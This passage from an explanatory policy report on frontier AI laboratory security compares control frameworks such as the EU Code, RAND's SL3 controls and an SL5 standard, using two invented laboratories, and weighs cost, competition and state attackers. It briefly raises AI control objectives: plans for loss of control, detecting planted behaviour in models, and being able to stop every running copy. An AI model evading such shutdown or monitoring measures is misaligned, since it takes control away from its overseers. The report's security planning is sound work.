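Several of the weaknesses matter directly for security. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept, often because its thresholds used words such as "severe" with no way to measure them. Without a figure for acceptable risk, a laboratory cannot work out which objectives are essential. Many frameworks used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions. Plans for loss of control mostly described research the company hoped to do. Seven of the 12 companies scored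 zero on involving internal auditors.

These scores measure what companies have promised on paper. SaferAI acknowledges that the documents may not match practice, that it checked whether commitments were present and not how good they were, and that scoring involves judgement. A company with strong security would score badly if its policy were vague, and a detailed policy would score well even if staff ignored it. Some of the frameworks have since changed. The study is therefore good evidence that outsiders could not hold companies to their frameworks in late 2025, but it gives little indication of which company was best protected against theft.

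A laboratory should not adopt another company's framework as its set of objectives. Its own framework can name the set it has chosen, the attacker it intends to defend against, and the date by which it will comply.

### Ranking the remaining sets

The laboratory then compares the surviving sets on four criteria:

- Cost to research is the work that staff lose to approvals, isolation and slower tools.
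- Speed of adoption is how soon the protection will work.
- Adaptability is how easily the laboratory can replace a control when technology changes.
- Fit with the law is how much of the work also counts towards legal duties.

The board scores each set from 1 (poor) to 5 (good) on each criterion, multiplies the scores by weights that reflect its priorities, and adds them up. It should fix the weights before it sees any totals, because otherwise it could adjust them until its favourite set has the highest total.

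Two invented laboratories illustrate the method. Midway sells access to a mid-range model, somewhat more capable than the best one the public can download, and has customers in Europe. Its board worries about a criminal group and a dishonest employee, and considers theft of the weights the only irreversible loss. Midway's three essential objectives are to account for every copy of the weights, to prevent anyone from copying them alone, and to prevent any single account from disabling two barriers.

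Appendix 4 lacks the last two, so Midway adds them. The example assumes that Midway has checked RAND's 262 controls line by line and found that they cover all three objectives. The SL5 standard, together with the high baseline it builds on, also remains a candidate, because defences against a state should stop criminals too. The scores and weights are illustrative.

| Criterion | Weight | EU Code with two additions | RAND's SL3 controls | SL5 standard |
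|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to research | 30% | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Speed of adoption | 20% | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Adaptability | 20% | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Fit with the law | 30% | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 4.1 | 3.2 | 1.8 |

The EU Code scores low on speed because Midway would have to work out for itself which controls are strong enough for its Security Goal, whereas RAND has already made a list. The Code does well on adaptability because signatories can replace the default measures.

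Midway's result is fairly stable. If the board gave the law no weight, the EU Code would still win by 3.7 to 3.3. RAND's controls would win if speed counted for more than about 45 per cent of the total, with the other weights reduced in proportion. A board might reasonably give speed that much weight if criminals had just robbed a competitor. No choice of weights puts the SL5 standard first, because the EU Code scores higher on every criterion.

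Summit, the other laboratory, uses its best model mainly inside the company and expects to automate most of its AI research within two years. Its attacker is a top-priority operation by a capable state, OC5. Most sets drop out immediately:

- RAND's SL3 controls are for much weaker attackers.
- Appendix 4 has no objectives for suppliers or research secrets, and aims only to reduce the risk of sabotage.
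- RAND's 2024 benchmarks include a level for OC5 but concentrate on theft, so they do too little about tampering.

That leaves the SL5 standard, with Summit adding the objectives that the draft leaves out. The main one is being able to stop every running copy of a model. Two essential objectives, on hardware tampering and planted behaviour, are still marked "not met". Summit's remaining choice is whether to operate at SL5 as soon as the buildings and hardware are ready, or to prepare everything and switch over only when its models become capable enough.

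| Criterion | Weight | Operate at SL5 as soon as possible | Prepare now, switch over later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to research | 40% | 1 | 4 |
| Speed of adoption | 30% | 4 | 2 |
| Adaptability | 20% | 2 | 4 |
| Fit with the law | 10% | 3 | 3 |
| Weighted total | | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Waiting is the better choice unless speed gets more than about 53 per cent of the weight. But the weights matter only while Summit's current model does not yet need protection against OC5. Once it does, a plan to switch later fails the first stage because it leaves essential objectives unmet until the switch, and its small burden on research no longer counts.

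### When to combine sets

Midway can keep RAND's controls by using the EU Code to state what it must achieve and RAND's list to decide how. The EU Code encourages this, because signatories must tell the AI Office how far their protections align with international standards or other guidance, and the text gives RAND's 2024 study as an example. Midway would then get most of the speed of RAND's list and the legal benefits of the EU Code.

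Combining two sets works best when one is a baseline and the other is an overlay designed for it. RAND's SL3 controls and the SL5 standard both build on SP 800-53, so a laboratory that starts with SL3 and later moves to SL5 can keep much of its paperwork and many of its controls. A laboratory that started with a differently arranged catalogue would have to match hundreds of entries by hand.

An overlay has to be applied to the baseline it assumes. NIST's *COSAiS Predictive AI annotated outline* (2026) assumes that an organisation already has the controls for moderate-impact systems. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues assumes most of the controls in high-security baselines. A laboratory that applied the SL5 overlay to the moderate baseline could implement the whole draft and still lack some of the controls it assumes.

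Two sets can also contradict each other. The EU Code's default for detecting intruders is to install monitoring tools on all networks and devices, whereas the SL5 draft allows only the minimum necessary software in a weight enclave. A monitoring tool on an enclave server might catch an intruder, but it also adds software whose flaws an attacker could exploit. The laboratory could instead monitor the enclave's network traffic from separate equipment and explain to the AI Office why this achieves the same objective.

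Such conflicts need a rule decided in advance. Impact Level 6 combines four sets of requirements, and the *SL5 Control Catalog* lists them so that each overrides the ones before it. For a frontier laboratory, a sensible rule is that the set designed against the strongest attacker takes precedence unless the law forbids it.

A laboratory should choose a single set when a second would add only another audit. Midway gains little from a separate assessment against the AI Controls Matrix unless a customer asks for it. For its agents, it would do better to add a short specialised text, such as the ten voluntary practices on training and testing incidents that ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* describes.

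### Security levels and the owner's policy

One objection to security levels is that they lead people to confuse security with the enforcement of policy. A policy sets out who may use a model and for what, and security stops other people from overriding it. A laboratory at SL5 can still sell its model to a reckless customer, publish the weights or use them to build something dangerous, and none of this is a security failure if the right people approved it. A politician who demands SL5 for every powerful model may believe that this limits what laboratories do with their models, but it mainly keeps the models under the laboratories' control.

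The objection is correct about what the levels measure, but the levels are still useful because no policy for a model can work if a thief has a copy that the policy does not reach. Some security controls also restrain the owner. If two people must approve every release, a chief executive cannot secretly release a model alone. But the two approvers can still agree to something unwise, so rules about acceptable use need their own objectives and overseers.

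The levels are also separate from the means of enforcing them, though the two can be confused. RAND's framework for research secrets calls itself "descriptive rather than prescriptive": it helps a laboratory work out what it would need to stop a given attacker, but not whether it should. RAND covers enforcement in a separate report on how the nuclear, chemical and health-care sectors get companies to adopt security standards. A regulator that wants to use the levels would still have to decide which models need which level, who checks, and what happens to a company that falls short, because the definitions of SL3 and SL5 don't settle these questions.

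### The careful laboratory in a race

Strict sets may also put the laboratory that adopts them at a competitive disadvantage. Suppose, for illustration, that SL5 slows research by a fifth. A laboratory that followed it for two years would end up 4.8 months behind an equally able competitor that ignored it. Customers and researchers might move to the competitor, and the company with weaker protection would then have the most advanced models.

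Theft also weakens a laboratory's competitive position, but perhaps not enough to change the decision. If the careful laboratory starts with a six-month lead that a theft would wipe out, a 30 per cent chance of theft means an expected loss of 1.8 months. Even if SL5 removed that risk completely, the laboratory would give up 4.8 months to save an expected 1.8. Much of the harm from a stolen model falls on other people, such as victims of cyberattacks, so a company that considers only its own position will invest too little in security.

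*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, includes among its tests for any policy that it should not systematically disadvantage more cautious laboratories and countries. This test is a strong argument for common rules for competitors rather than reliance on volunteers. The EU Code does poorly on it. A signatory that expects state attackers has to name them in its Security Goal and pay for defences against them, while a signatory that sees no such danger can pay less. If the regulator specified which attackers signatories must defend against for each grade of model, a signatory would no longer have to pay more for being candid about the threats it expects.

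Common rules within the EU or the United States would not bind laboratories elsewhere. Governments could reduce the disadvantage to laboratories that are bound by paying for what every laboratory needs, such as secure chip designs and threat intelligence. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied AI companies' security, told the Financial Times that the companies need classified threat assessments and specialist help. Anne Neuberger, a former senior official at the National Security Agency, put more of the responsibility on the companies, which she said "should frankly be required to do a lot more". Gupta reports both views in *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*, and they are compatible because a government can require protection and help to pay for it.

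### Can a private company stop a leading state?

The most discouraging objection is that no private set of controls can stop a state determined to get a model. Current practice gives this objection considerable support. In December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. The report relied partly on two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. But Anthropic had already acknowledged in August that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or states using advanced methods, and it did not believe that any leading developer had reached that standard.

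Even the SL5 draft does not guarantee protection against such attackers, but RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) gives a more optimistic assessment of the narrower task of securing SL5 sites that would run models but not train them. Hardware called a data diode would let information flow in only one direction, and engineers would use mathematical proofs to check critical components. RAND argues that companies could build such sites today with proven technology. The drawbacks are limited connectivity, software that rarely changes and tight restrictions on physical access, so RAND recommends such sites for national security, emergency response and trials.

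This is a good answer to the claim that SL5 is impossible in principle, but it is still only a design. RAND is still urging others to begin detailed design and prototypes, so there is no record of such a site withstanding an attack by a state. It is also of little use to Summit's researchers, who need to change their software every day.

Defences that a leading state can beat are still worth having if they force it to use scarcer resources. Even a leading state reserves OC5 operations for a few top priorities, so a laboratory that stops most OC4 operations needs to worry only if its model becomes one of those priorities. A model that can automate AI research may well become one, so Summit has to go beyond SL4.

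### Prepare now, activate within six months

The SL5 Task Force answers these objections by separating readiness from operation. A laboratory does the slow work in advance, postpones most of the restrictions that would hinder its researchers, and stays able to activate SL5 within six months.

For Summit, the plan could look like this:

1. It starts work now on secure buildings and agrees hardware features with its chip suppliers.
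2. It introduces RAND's SL3 controls over the next six to 12 months, so that it has reasonable protection against criminals while it prepares.
3. It vets future custodians and trains them in the procedures.
4. It moves an older model into a finished enclave and has researchers work with it for a few weeks under the full rules.
5. When its forecasts or tests reach a level agreed in advance, it stops adding unscreened software, moves its best models into the enclaves and disconnects the network.

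In the race example, a laboratory that operated at SL5 for only the last six months of the two years would fall 1.2 months behind instead of 4.8, which is much easier to ask of a company. Waiting also reduces the risk of adopting SL5 needlessly, because a laboratory whose models improve more slowly than expected never has to accept the full restrictions.

The delay leaves Summit with weaker protection for the first 18 months, and attackers can use that time to prepare. A spy hired in the first year may be a trusted custodian by the second. Hardware tampered with before activation remains compromised afterwards, and activation cannot recover research secrets that have already leaked. Summit therefore needs to apply its strictest vetting and supply checks early to the people and equipment it plans to use at SL5, though ordinary researchers can keep working as before.

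The choice of trigger is just as important. The EU Code already requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier they have reached, and these estimates can be probabilities. Suppose Summit thinks its critical model is equally likely to arrive at any time between six and 18 months from now. If Summit begins activation today, it will be ready in time. If it waits three months, there is a 25 per cent chance that the model arrives first, and if it waits six months, the chance is 50 per cent.

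A board that waits for proof that the model is dangerous will thus almost certainly be late. It should decide what chance of being late it will accept, set the trigger accordingly, and agree in advance that training stops if the model arrives before the enclave is ready. That agreement will be hard to keep if a competitor is close behind. Summit can make it more credible by giving someone outside the research team, such as an independent board committee, the power to start the six-month clock.
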